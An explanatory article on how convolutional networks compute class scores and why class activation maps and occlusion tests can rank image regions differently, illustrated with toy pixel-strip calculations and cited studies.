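# Why class activation maps and occlusion tests can disagree about which features matter in the same trained network

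## How a convolutional network reaches a class score, and what it means to rank its inputs

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images, scans or other signals into classes. Its accuracy is easy to measure, but researchers cannot tell by inspecting the millions of numbers inside it which parts of an image an answer depends on. They therefore compute heatmaps, which colour each part of the image by how much it matters to the output. Two common kinds are the class activation map, which combines the activity in the network's last convolutional layer, and the occlusion map, which shows how much the output changes when each part of the image is covered in turn.

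Class activation maps and occlusion tests of the same network need not agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Convolutional Neural Network for Identifying Bilateral Opacities on Chest X-rays* (2023) shows both for a network that detects cloudy areas in the lungs. Grad-CAM, a widely used class activation method, highlighted the whole lung region or each lung as a block, while the occlusion maps of the same X-rays highlighted smaller patches that corresponded well with the cloudy areas. These maps differed mostly in extent. The contrast was sharper for cat photographs in *Domain randomization for neural network classification* (2021). Grad-CAM highlighted the ears and eyes, while the occlusion maps spread across the image with slightly more emphasis on a single eye, so the two methods gave different answers about whether the ears mattered.

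The two methods can also agree. Herzog, Brändli and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, applied both to networks that use brain scans to predict recovery from stroke, and the average maps highlighted similar regions. Understanding why the methods agree on one network and disagree on another requires knowing how a network turns an image into a prediction.

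### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, or three in colour. The first layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every stop it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Many networks then set negative totals to zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The results form a feature map, a grid whose values are high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter produces one feature map, which is one channel of the layer. Each position (a cell of the grid) has one number, its activation, in every channel. The next layer's filters slide over all the channels at once, so later channels can respond to an eye or a wheel rather than just an edge.

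A strip of four pixels with brightness 1, 2, 7 and 4 illustrates the arithmetic. One filter detects rising brightness by subtracting each pixel's value from that of its right-hand neighbour, and another detects falling brightness by subtracting in the opposite order.

| Channel | Pixels 1–2 | Pixels 2–3 | Pixels 3–4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Falling | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

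Pooling then reduces each feature map to a single number, here its average. For each class, the final layer multiplies these averages by that class's weights and adds the results. Suppose the class "ridge" has a weight of 1 for both channels, and the class "drop" has 0 for rising and 1 for falling. Ridge then scores 2 + 1 = 3 and drop scores 1. These class scores, also known as logits, can take any value, including negative ones. Softmax converts them into class probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Since *e*³ ≈ 20.1 and *e*¹ ≈ 2.7, ridge has a probability of 0.88 and drop 0.12, so the network predicts ridge.

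The same change to an input can affect a class's score and its probability differently. Darkening the fourth pixel from 4 to 3 raises the average of the falling channel and both class scores by 1/3. The probability of ridge doesn't change, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The fourth pixel therefore affects the ridge score but, as long as it remains darker than the third, has no effect on the ridge probability. Two people who rank the same four pixels by the same method can get different orders if one uses the score and the other uses the probability. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) makes a related point with an image of a sports car, whose heatmap changes with the type of question it is used to answer.

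Real networks do the same thing on a larger scale. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, as *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) notes. For an image 224 pixels across, each grid position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. Networks differ in what they do after this layer. The prostate-cancer network in *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the highest activation in each channel, so the other positions do not enter the score. On the strip, that rule would give 5 and 3 instead of 2 and 1. The stroke network of Herzog and colleagues averages each channel but passes the averages through two more layers before the output, so no single weight connects a channel to a class.

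A position usually depends on much more of the input than its 32-pixel square. The part of the input that can influence it is called its receptive field, and this grows with every layer. On the strip it is two pixels wide, and a second layer with filters two cells wide would make it three. In ResNet-18, the filter sizes and step lengths produce a receptive field 435 pixels wide by the last layer, wider than the image. Pixels near the middle of the field have many more routes to the position than pixels at its edge, and usually more influence. Still, a high activation in a corner cell may be caused by pixels outside that corner.

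### What a gradient describes

Many heatmap methods use the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when one number changes slightly and all others stay fixed. For the ridge score, the gradients of the four pixels are −1/3, 0, 2/3 and −1/3. Brightening the third pixel from 7 to 8 raises the score from 3 to 3.67. The second pixel has a gradient of zero even though the network uses it twice, because brightening it increases the first rise by exactly as much as it reduces the second. Activations inside the network also have gradients. For ridge, each activation in the strip's feature maps has a gradient of 1/3, its channel's weight of 1 divided by three positions.

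These figures hold only for small changes. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), in its account of the early gradient maps, describes the gradient as a straight-line approximation to the class score around one image. The approximation can be far off for larger changes. If the third pixel drops from 7 to 0, the gradient predicts a ridge score of −1.67. The actual score is 2.33, because the third pixel is now darker than both its neighbours, so activations that had been zero become nonzero.

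The ranking can also depend on whether one starts from the score or the probability. In the two-class stroke network of Herzog and colleagues, the gradient of the probability *p* is the gradient of the underlying score times *p*(1 − *p*). That factor is the same for every position, so their ranking stays the same, although the values shrink to about a hundredth when *p* is 0.99. With several separate class scores, the positions share no common factor, and their ranking can change.

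### Attribution, and why often only the order counts

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a list of values that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the input features. Some methods, but not all, guarantee that the values add up to the output for the image minus the output for a reference input, such as a blank image. A single pixel means little by itself, so people mostly rank regions, treating each square of pixels or stretch of a signal as one unit.

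Suppose one method gives three regions the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 4, 1 and 3. The 0.9 and the 4 can't be compared directly, because the two methods may use different units, but the rankings can. Both methods rank the first region highest, and they disagree on the order of the other two. Researchers commonly discard the absolute sizes as well. Jovovic, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs*, did so by rescaling every occlusion map to run from 0 to 1 before averaging the maps. An isolated saliency value is hard to interpret, according to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025); it is clearer to report, for example, that ink markings on a skin photograph score higher than the lesion.

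A ranking treats small and large differences in value alike, and the order of regions whose values are all close to zero may be little more than noise.

### Three meanings of "this region matters"

A ranking needs a quantity to rank by, and "importance" can stand for at least three.

- **Contribution:** how much of the output came from the region.
- **Necessity:** how far the output would fall without it.
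- **Sufficiency:** how high the output would be with that region alone.

To see how they can differ, suppose a network computes its cat score by adding an ear response to the larger of two eye responses. If both eye responses are 5 and the ear response is 2, the score is 7.

| Region | Contribution, if the eyes share equally | Fall in score without it | Score from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
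| Right eye | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ear | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ear comes last by contribution and by sufficiency, and first by necessity. All three columns are correct. Contribution is the least settled of the three because it depends on a rule for dividing credit. One rule splits the 5 equally between the eyes. Another credits all of it to whichever eye responded slightly more strongly, which would rank one eye first and the other last. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which of two attributions is correct usually ill-posed for this sort of reason, since each attribution follows from its own assumptions.

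Necessity and sufficiency also have a yes-or-no form, which depends on the scores of the other classes. If "dog" scores 4, the ear is neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction "cat", because the network still predicts "cat" without the ear (5 against 4) and would not predict it from the ear alone (2 against 4).

The toy cat has no region that both preserves the prediction when it is all that remains and makes the prediction collapse when masked, and photographs with repeated objects may not either. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) bases a derivation on the assumption that every image has such a region. In *EXP-CAM* (2025), a search for a minimal explanation of an image with two zucchinis ended with a mask that mainly kept one of them, at a confidence of 0.89. That zucchini was nearly sufficient for the prediction,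 and if the other would have served as well, neither was necessary.

All three meanings concern the network's output, not the world. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. The highway may contribute to the score, and the prediction may even fail without it, but being on a highway is not part of what makes an object a car.

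### One prediction or many, and why people look

The explanations so far have been local, meaning that each deals with a single prediction, for instance by showing which brain regions led a network to classify one person as having Alzheimer's disease. A global explanation describes the patterns that a network uses over a whole dataset. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) draw this distinction in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* and add that global explanations are very hard to obtain, which is one reason local ones are so common.

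Class activation maps and occlusion maps are both local, meaning that each explains the network's output for a single image. People often average them to get a global picture, and this sometimes works. Herzog and colleagues' averaged maps highlighted parts of the frontal lobe that change with age when the network received only brain scans, but not when it also received the patient's age as a separate input. However, averaging combines maps by position, and the same position can show different things in different images. Jovovic and colleagues found that the central retina held 52.1% of the occlusion total in correctly identified cancer patients and 50.9% in correctly identified controls. They had not aligned the photographs, and they warn that their averages would emphasise the centre in any case. They treat the figures only as evidence against reliance on lighting artefacts near the edge.

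That kind of check is the most common practical reason to consult a heatmap. Mucsányi and colleagues remark that if ten AI doctors diagnosed stomach cancer and recommended chemotherapy, most people would want someone to point out the cancer in the scan. A classifier can do well on a benchmark and still rely on a coincidence in its data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) raises this risk for malaria diagnosis. A hospital's X-rays may carry a marker that happens to go with a disease, and if the test X-rays carry it too, test accuracy will not reveal that the classifier relies on it.

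*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, creates this situation deliberately. It trains networks to tell cats from automobiles in small photographs, with 300 training images per class. The first network trained on the ordinary images. The second trained on the same images, but with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every automobile image. The second network reached 98.0% accuracy on test images with the square and 63.0% on clean ones, while the first reached 83.5% and 86.5%, respectively. On images with the square, the Grad-CAM peak always fell inside it for the second network, which had learned the shortcut, and never did for the first.

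On clean images, which did not contain the square, the shortcut network's map still peaked in that corner 92% of the time. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, since the map exposed the shortcut even when its trigger was missing. However, the corner may not have affected the output. The missing square may have counted as evidence for "cat", in which case the corner did matter, or the map may have highlighted a patch of background that made no difference to the prediction. The peak would be in the same place in both cases, so its location does not show which one occurred.

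## How class activation maps are computed

A class activation method multiplies the activations in a network's last convolutional layer by weights, adds up the products at each position, and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. The methods differ mainly in where the weights come from.

In the formulas, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k in row i and column j of the grid, Z is the number of positions (49 on a 7 by 7 grid), and S is the score of the class the map is computed for. Σₖ is a sum over all channels, and Σᵢⱼ is a sum over all positions.

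### The original method

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised the class activation map (CAM) for networks that average each feature map (global average pooling) and then apply a single linear layer, as in the example of the four-pixel strip. With wₖ for the class's weight for channel k, the score is:

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

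The order of the two sums makes no difference to the result. Adding over the channels first gives one number per position, and these numbers form the map M:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

The class score is the average of M over the grid. Zhou and colleagues conclude that M(i, j) directly indicates how important position (i, j) is. This is right if importance means contribution, because each position adds M(i, j)/Z to the score. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each class score. The map leaves it out because it doesn't come from any position. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

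On the strip, the activations are 1, 5 and 0 in the rising channel and 0, 0 and 3 in the falling channel. Ridge weights both channels by 1, so its map is 1, 5 and 3, and the average of those values is its score, 3. Drop weights the rising channel by 0 and the falling channel by 1, so its map is 0, 0 and 3.

*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) applies the same formula to signals recorded over time, which are also one-dimensional inputs. On one dataset, the map for one class was highest where the signal dropped sharply, and the map for another class was highest along a plateau in the middle.

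An image network's class activation map is much coarser than the image. Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge it, fills the gaps between grid positions with weighted averages of the nearest values. The last layer computes nothing at a finer scale than the grid, so the ranking of regions smaller than a grid cell depends partly on neighbouring cells. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from the image network GoogLeNet to refine its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. Boxes drawn from the maps then failed to locate the object in 43.0% of images, down from 49.3%, counting the network's five highest-scoring classes. They attributed the original network's poorer result to its coarse grid, although they had also added a convolutional layer and retrained the network.

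### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG have several fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the score, so there is no single wₖ to read off. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained. For VGG, this raised the classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using gradients as a substitute for the missing weights:

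αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

G(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

The expression ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the gradient of the class score with respect to one activation. Its average over all positions is αₖ, the channel weight. G is the Grad-CAM map, and ReLU sets its negative values to zero. Software then enlarges the map and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. This takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. The method also works for outputs other than class scores, such as the probability of a caption.

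Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging. The gradient of a channel can be large at one position and small or negative at another, but Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by the same αₖ. Each feature map therefore enters the sum with its own pattern intact, or inverted if αₖ is negative. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

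H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

The difference matters when the later layers treat positions differently. If a network has no pooling and its linear layer has a separate weight for every activation on the strip, those weights are the gradients.

| | Pixels 1–2 | Pixels 2–3 | Pixels 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: activation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Rising: gradient | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling: activation | 0 | 0 | 3 |
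| Falling: gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The class score is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, and the HiResCAM values are exactly the amounts that the three positions add to it. Grad-CAM ranks the middle position first, even though that position adds the least, because it has the largest activation, 5. Grad-CAM multiplies this activation by the average gradient of 1 instead of the local gradient of 0.2. It would highlight the position even if the local gradient were 0, which is one way a map can highlight a region the network does not use.

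Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM reproduces the contributions in this way for any network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. They do not prove this for networks with several fully connected layers, where the gradient gives only the effect of small changes.

### When all three maps are the same

With average pooling and one linear layer, the methods of Zhou, Selvaraju, and Draelos and Carin give the same map at the last convolutional layer. The proof is short. In the formula for S, each activation Aₖ(i, j) appears once, multiplied by wₖ/Z. Its gradient is therefore

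∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) = wₖ/Z

The right-hand side does not depend on i or j, so the gradient is the same at every position in a channel. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by this gradient, wₖ/Z, which gives M(i, j)/Z. Grad-CAM averages the gradients first, but they are all equal, so αₖ = wₖ/Z and the sum is again M(i, j)/Z. Rescaling the map removes the constant factor 1/Z. On the strip, the gradient-based maps for ridge are 1/3, 5/3 and 1, a third of the original 1, 5 and 3. This comparison assumes that all three methods finish their maps in the same way, since applying ReLU to only one of them could make it differ.

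Draelos and Carin note that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in average pooling and one linear layer. To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, they had to build variants of a ResNet and a DenseNet without the pooling, because the two methods would have given identical maps on the standard versions. Grad-CAM maps from a standard ResNet are therefore in effect the original CAM maps, if they are computed at the last convolutional layer and from the class score.

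Two small departures from these conditions have different effects. The first is adding layers after the pooling, as in the stroke network of Herzog and colleagues. The score still depends on the positions only through the channel averages, so all positions in a channel share one gradient and Grad-CAM still matches HiResCAM before ReLU. However, the original CAM has no wₖ to use, and the values may no longer add up to the score.

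The other departure is to take gradients of the class probability instead of the class score. If ridge and drop are the only classes, the probability of ridge depends on the difference between their scores. The falling channel contributes equally to both scores, so the gradient of the probability with respect to that channel is zero. Both gradient-based maps then become proportional to 1, 5 and 0, while the original map remains 1, 5 and 3. Changing the output being explained therefore moves the last position from second place to third.

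### Channel weights from masking and ablation

Quantities other than gradients can also substitute for wₖ. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) give an example of misleading gradient-based weights. For one image, they kept only the part that a given channel highlighted and recorded how much the class score rose. The channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, produced the smallest rise, below those from channels with weights of 0.027 and 0.021.

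Score-CAM uses the result of such a masking test as the weight. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which turns it into a mask, Hₖ. Multiplying the image X by this mask leaves the pixels where the channel is most active and fades out the others. The network then scores the masked image, and softmax converts the scores for all the channels into weights:

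Cₖ = S(X × Hₖ) − S(X₀)

αₖ = exp(Cₖ) / Σₘ exp(Cₘ)

Here X₀ is a baseline image, such as a blank one, exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets, and the sum in the denominator runs over all channels m. The map is again the ReLU of Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j). The baseline does not affect the final weights, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax unchanged.

Because of the softmax, a channel whose masked image scores 3 points higher than another's receives about 20 times the weight. The softmax also makes every weight positive, even for a channel whose mask lowers the class score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, point out that the final ReLU is then redundant if the activations have already passed through a ReLU, since there are no negative values to remove. For an image of a dog and a cat, Wang and colleagues found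 that using raw scores as weights made the "cat" map highlight both animals, while softmax weights largely confined it to the cat.

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, switch channels off instead. With Sₖ for the class score after setting the whole of feature map k to zero, the channel weight is

αₖ = (S − Sₖ) / S

Ablation-CAM weights each channel by the fraction of the class score that disappears when the channel is removed. This roughly measures how necessary the channel is, while Score-CAM roughly measures how nearly sufficient the channel's part of the image is, and these are two of the meanings of importance. Both methods are hybrids because they get their weights from a perturbation but compute the map with the usual weighted sum.

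Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM each assign one score to a whole channel, so neither is an occlusion test of regions. An occlusion test replaces one region of the input and so can affect every channel, while Ablation-CAM removes one channel at every position. This measures how much the channel matters as a whole but not where on the grid it matters, so the map takes the locations from the activations. Score-CAM's masks do select parts of the image, but each mask yields a single number, which then multiplies the entire feature map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write several class activation methods in one notation and find that, among these, only HiResCAM lets the multiplier vary within a feature map.

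Ablation-CAM also differs slightly from the original CAM in a network with average pooling and one linear layer, where Grad-CAM does not. Switching off channel k in such a network lowers the class score by wₖ times the channel's average activation, so that average affects the map through both the channel's weight and its activations. If the first pixel of the strip were 0 instead of 1, the rising activations would be 2, 5 and 0 and the falling ones still 0, 0 and 3. The original map for ridge would be 2, 5 and 3. Ablation-CAM would give the rising channel a weight of 0.7 and the falling channel 0.3, for a map of 1.4, 3.5 and 0.9, which ranks the first position above the last instead of below it.

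On real images the difference may be modest. Desai and Ramaswamy showed a ResNet-50 only the top 20% of pixels according to each map and measured the average drop in its confidence. The drop was 31.0% for Ablation-CAM and 31.7% for Grad-CAM. The gap was wider for VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. With the top 30% of pixels, its confidence dropped 38.9% for Ablation-CAM and 43.4% for Grad-CAM. Similar averages show only that the regions the two methods select are about equally useful to the network. The methods may still rank regions differently in individual images.

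The hybrids are slow because each channel needs its own forward pass, and a ResNet can have 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer, as in the chest X-ray networks of *Improving Explainability of Image Classification in Scenarios with Class Overlap* (2020). *Cluster-CAM* (2023) reports that they usually need hundreds or even thousands of passes per image, compared with one for the gradient-based methods. In *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, Pham (2023) reviews alternatives including Recipro-CAM, which keeps the activations at one position at a time and records the class score. It needs only 49 masks on a 7 by 7 grid and measures positions directly instead of weighting channels.

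### What ReLU and scaling remove

The finishing steps discard information that an occlusion test keeps. Suppose the strip has a third class, "climb", with a weight of 1 for the rising channel and −1 for the falling channel. Its score is 2 − 1 = 1, and its raw map is 1, 5 and −3. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives two common ways of scaling such a map to between 0 and 1. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. The other, min–max scaling, subtracts the minimum and divides by the range.

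| | Pixels 1–2 | Pixels 2–3 | Pixels 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| ReLU, then division by the maximum | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Min–max scaling | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last position is evidence against "climb", and the score would rise without it. After ReLU its value is 0, the same as for a position with no evidence. An occlusion test can distinguish the two cases, because covering evidence against a class gives a negative occlusion effect and covering an irrelevant region has no effect. Ranked by absolute value, the last position is also second in the raw map but last after ReLU.

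Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. In their tests, leaving it out raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but it does not show that the negative values were inaccurate as a description of the network. They recover this negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them, which produces a map of the regions that count against a class.

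Min–max scaling keeps the negative positions in order, but zero no longer maps to zero. In the "climb" map, a position with no evidence would receive 3/8 (about 0.38) and look moderately important. The lowest value also affects how the other positions are scaled. If the −3 were −35, the first position would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 even though its own evidence stayed the same. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes this effect in real maps, where an exceptionally low minimum can raise the values so far that nearly the whole image counts as the object.

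Both kinds of scaling preserve the order of any values that ReLU has not already merged, so scaling alone cannot explain why a class activation map and an occlusion map rank regions differently. Scaling does remove the magnitude of the values. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore regard normalisation as a remaining weakness of CAM, whose raw values have a simple relation to the class score. After division by the maximum, a value of 0.8 means 80% of the highest value in the same image, which could be a large or tiny part of the class score.

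Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still located the dog, which they count as robustness to the alteration. They may be right, since a class can have some evidence in its favour and still get a far lower probability than another. But scaling would give the map a peak of 1 as long as any position had a positive value, so its brightness doesn't show how much evidence for "boxer" remained.

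*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps concepts instead of classes, measured the problem on 200 images with an added tag and 200 without. Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum substantially increased activation on the images without the tag, compared with using the same bounds for every map of a concept. Brightness is therefore a poor basis for comparing maps of different images, or of different classes in one image. Occlusion effects don't have this problem if researchers leave them in units of score or probability.

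### "Global" and "attention"

"Global" has several meanings in this field. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the channel weight global because it applies to a whole feature map, even if it changes from image to image. The original wₖ is fixed after training, but in a network such as VGG the Grad-CAM weight αₖ can change with each input.

"Local" and "global" can also describe the scope of an explanation. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, uses the terms this way. In this sense, a class activation map is local regardless of its channel weights, and Sarpong and Commey accordingly include CAM-style methods in their survey of local attribution. Only an average of such maps over a dataset might count as global.

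*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines local and global differently. It calls a method local if it describes the response to infinitesimal changes, and global if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) uses similar definitions and classes occlusion as global. An occlusion map of a single X-ray is therefore local in scope but global in this sense, and two papers that give it opposite labels may not disagree. Wang and colleagues make the same contrast when they write that Score-CAM replaces "local sensitivity" with "global contribution".

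The word "attention" causes a similar confusion. Draelos and Carin call their heatmaps attention maps, and people often say that a network "attends to" the bright areas. Both uses are metaphorical. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, attention weights are numbers the network computes while making a prediction. They control how much information passes from one part of the input to another, so changing them can change the prediction. A class activation map is calculated after the prediction and has no effect on it.

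"Attention" can also refer literally to where people look. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a network that answers questions about pictures with maps of where people looked when answering the same questions. Across 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give zero. The network had no attention layers, so neither set of maps contained transformer attention weights.

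## How occlusion tests are computed, and how their settings change the ranking

An occlusion test uses only the network's output, not its activations, gradients or weights. The person running the test must choose the size of the region to cover, what to cover it with and which output to record, and any of these choices can change the ranking of the regions.

### The sliding patch

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network locates the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each stop. In general form, the test runs as follows:

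1. Choose a patch size *k*, a stride *s* (the distance between stops), a fill value, and an output such as the class score or the class probability.
2. Run the network on the original image and record the output.
3. Place the patch in the top-left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill value, and run the network again.
4. Subtract the new output from the original output.
5. Restore the pixels, move the patch by *s*, and repeat until the patch has crossed the whole image.
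6. Draw the map by giving each pixel the average result of all the patches that covered it.

The result of step 4 is the occlusion effect. With f for the chosen output, x for the image and x[R ← v] for the same image with region R replaced by the fill v, it is

E(R) = f(x) − f(x[R ← v])

A positive effect means the output fell, so the original pixels supported the class better than the fill did, while a negative effect means the output rose. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself rather than the change in it, so low values in their maps mark the important regions.

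An occlusion test runs the network once on the original image and once for each position of the patch. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch *k* pixels wide with a stride of *s* pixels takes (224 − *k*)/*s* + 1 positions in each direction. A 32-pixel patch takes 7 × 7 = 49 positions with a stride of 32, and 13 × 13 = 169 with a stride of 16. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, show maps made with a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 2, which would take 97 × 97 = 9,409 positions on this image. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

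In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, the strongest activity in a layer and the strongest effect on the output were in different places. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the most active feature map of the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but covering the wheel affected the output most. A single feature map is not a class activation map, because it has no class weights, but the disagreement is similar. In another photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face but not the ball made "tennis ball" the most probable class.

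A class probability can fall because a rival class such as "tennis ball" has gained, even when the class's own score hasn't changed. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, compared the two outputs on a photograph whose three highest-scoring classes were all types of elephant. The score maps looked much alike for the three types, but the probability maps differed, and the ears stood out as the feature that separated one type from the others. A ranking by probability therefore reflects how well each region distinguishes the class from its rivals, and may place a region that supports all of them near the bottom.

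### One strip, several rankings

The strip of four pixels with brightness 1, 2, 7 and 4 has a ridge score of (1 + 5 + 3)/3 = 3, the average size of the three steps between neighbours. The table gives the occlusion effect of each pixel for three fill values.

| Fill value | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
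| 3.5 (the strip's mean) | −0.17 | 0 | 2 | −0.17 | 3, 2, then 1 and 4 tied |
| 7 (as bright as the peak) | −1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4, then 2 and 3 tied, then 1 |

The fourth pixel ranks last with the black fill and first with the bright one. The black fill turns the drop from 7 to 4 into a drop from 7 to 0, which makes the ridge steeper and raises the score. The bright fill removes the drop. The third pixel, the peak of the ridge, already has the bright fill's value, so covering it with that fill has no effect. Occlusion with any constant fill misses the importance of regions that resemble the fill.

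Patch size can reorder the pixels just as much. A black patch two pixels wide, moved one pixel at a time, has an effect of −0.33 over pixels 1–2, 1.33 over pixels 2–3 and 2 over pixels 3–4. Averaging the effects of the patches that cover each pixel gives the four pixels values of −0.33, 0.5, 1.67 and 2. The fourth pixel moves from last place to first, even though the fill is still black. Its value rises partly because the patch that covers it also covers the third pixel, which flattens the right side of the ridge. The fourth pixel is also at the edge, where only one patch covers it, so its value isn't averaged with a smaller effect.

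Zintgraf and colleagues found that patch size affected their results on real photographs. They were surprised that replacing a single pixel measurably changed AlexNet's output, but the signs of such small effects were hard to interpret. Larger windows gave smoother maps, and very large ones blurred them. They note that the maps for different window sizes were not simply averages of one another, which is also true of the strip.

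### Sampled fills, random masks and learned masks

Three well-known methods change parts of this procedure. Prediction difference analysis, by Zintgraf and colleagues, changes the fill. Instead of using one grey value, it draws several replacements, runs the network on each and averages the resulting probabilities. The replacements can come from the same location in other images or from a statistical model that predicts likely values from the surrounding pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues prefer the model, which produced maps more concentrated on the object. With the model, a region ranks high only if it affects the prediction and is hard to guess from its surroundings, so a patch in the middle of an even coat of fur may rank low even if the network uses the fur.

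The method reports the change in the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of the change in probability. This doesn't change the ranking of single patches, because the odds rise whenever the probability does, but it can change the ranking of pixels once the method averages overlapping patches. Sampling requires many forward passes. A 224 × 224 image takes more than 460,000 with a 10 × 10 window that moves one pixel at a time and 10 samples per position. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per image with AlexNet and 70 with VGG.

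RISE changes which regions disappear together. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many regions at once, at random. They start from a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it, which dims some areas to black. After N such masks M₁ to M_N, the value of pixel u is

V(u) = Σₙ f(x × Mₙ) × Mₙ(u) / (N × E[M])

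where E[M] is the average value of the masks. Apart from the soft edges, this is the mean output over all the masks that leave the pixel visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. A sliding patch measures what the output loses when one region disappears from an otherwise complete image. RISE measures how high the output is, on average, when the region is present and about as much as the masks allow of everything else is missing.

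The toy cat's score is an ear response of 2 plus the larger of two eye responses, each of which is 5. Covering one region at a time ranks the ear first, because covering the ear lowers the score by 2, while covering one eye leaves it unchanged. RISE ranks the ear last, because if each region has an even chance of being visible, the mean score is 5.75 when the ear is visible and 6 when a given eye is.

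Learned-mask methods search for a mask instead of using fixed or random positions. As Petsiuk and colleagues describe it, the method of Fong and Vedaldi (2017) passes error signals backwards through the network to adjust the mask until it affects the output as much as possible. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, add that the mask should change the image as little as possible. The search needs gradients, so it requires access to the network's internals. It also produces one mask for the whole image, so it selects regions in combination and never tests any region on its own.

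### Something always takes the region's place

All of these methods replace a region rather than remove it, because a convolutional network cannot run on an image with missing pixels. The output can therefore respond to the new pixels as well as to the loss of the original ones. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon" regardless of what the piece contains.

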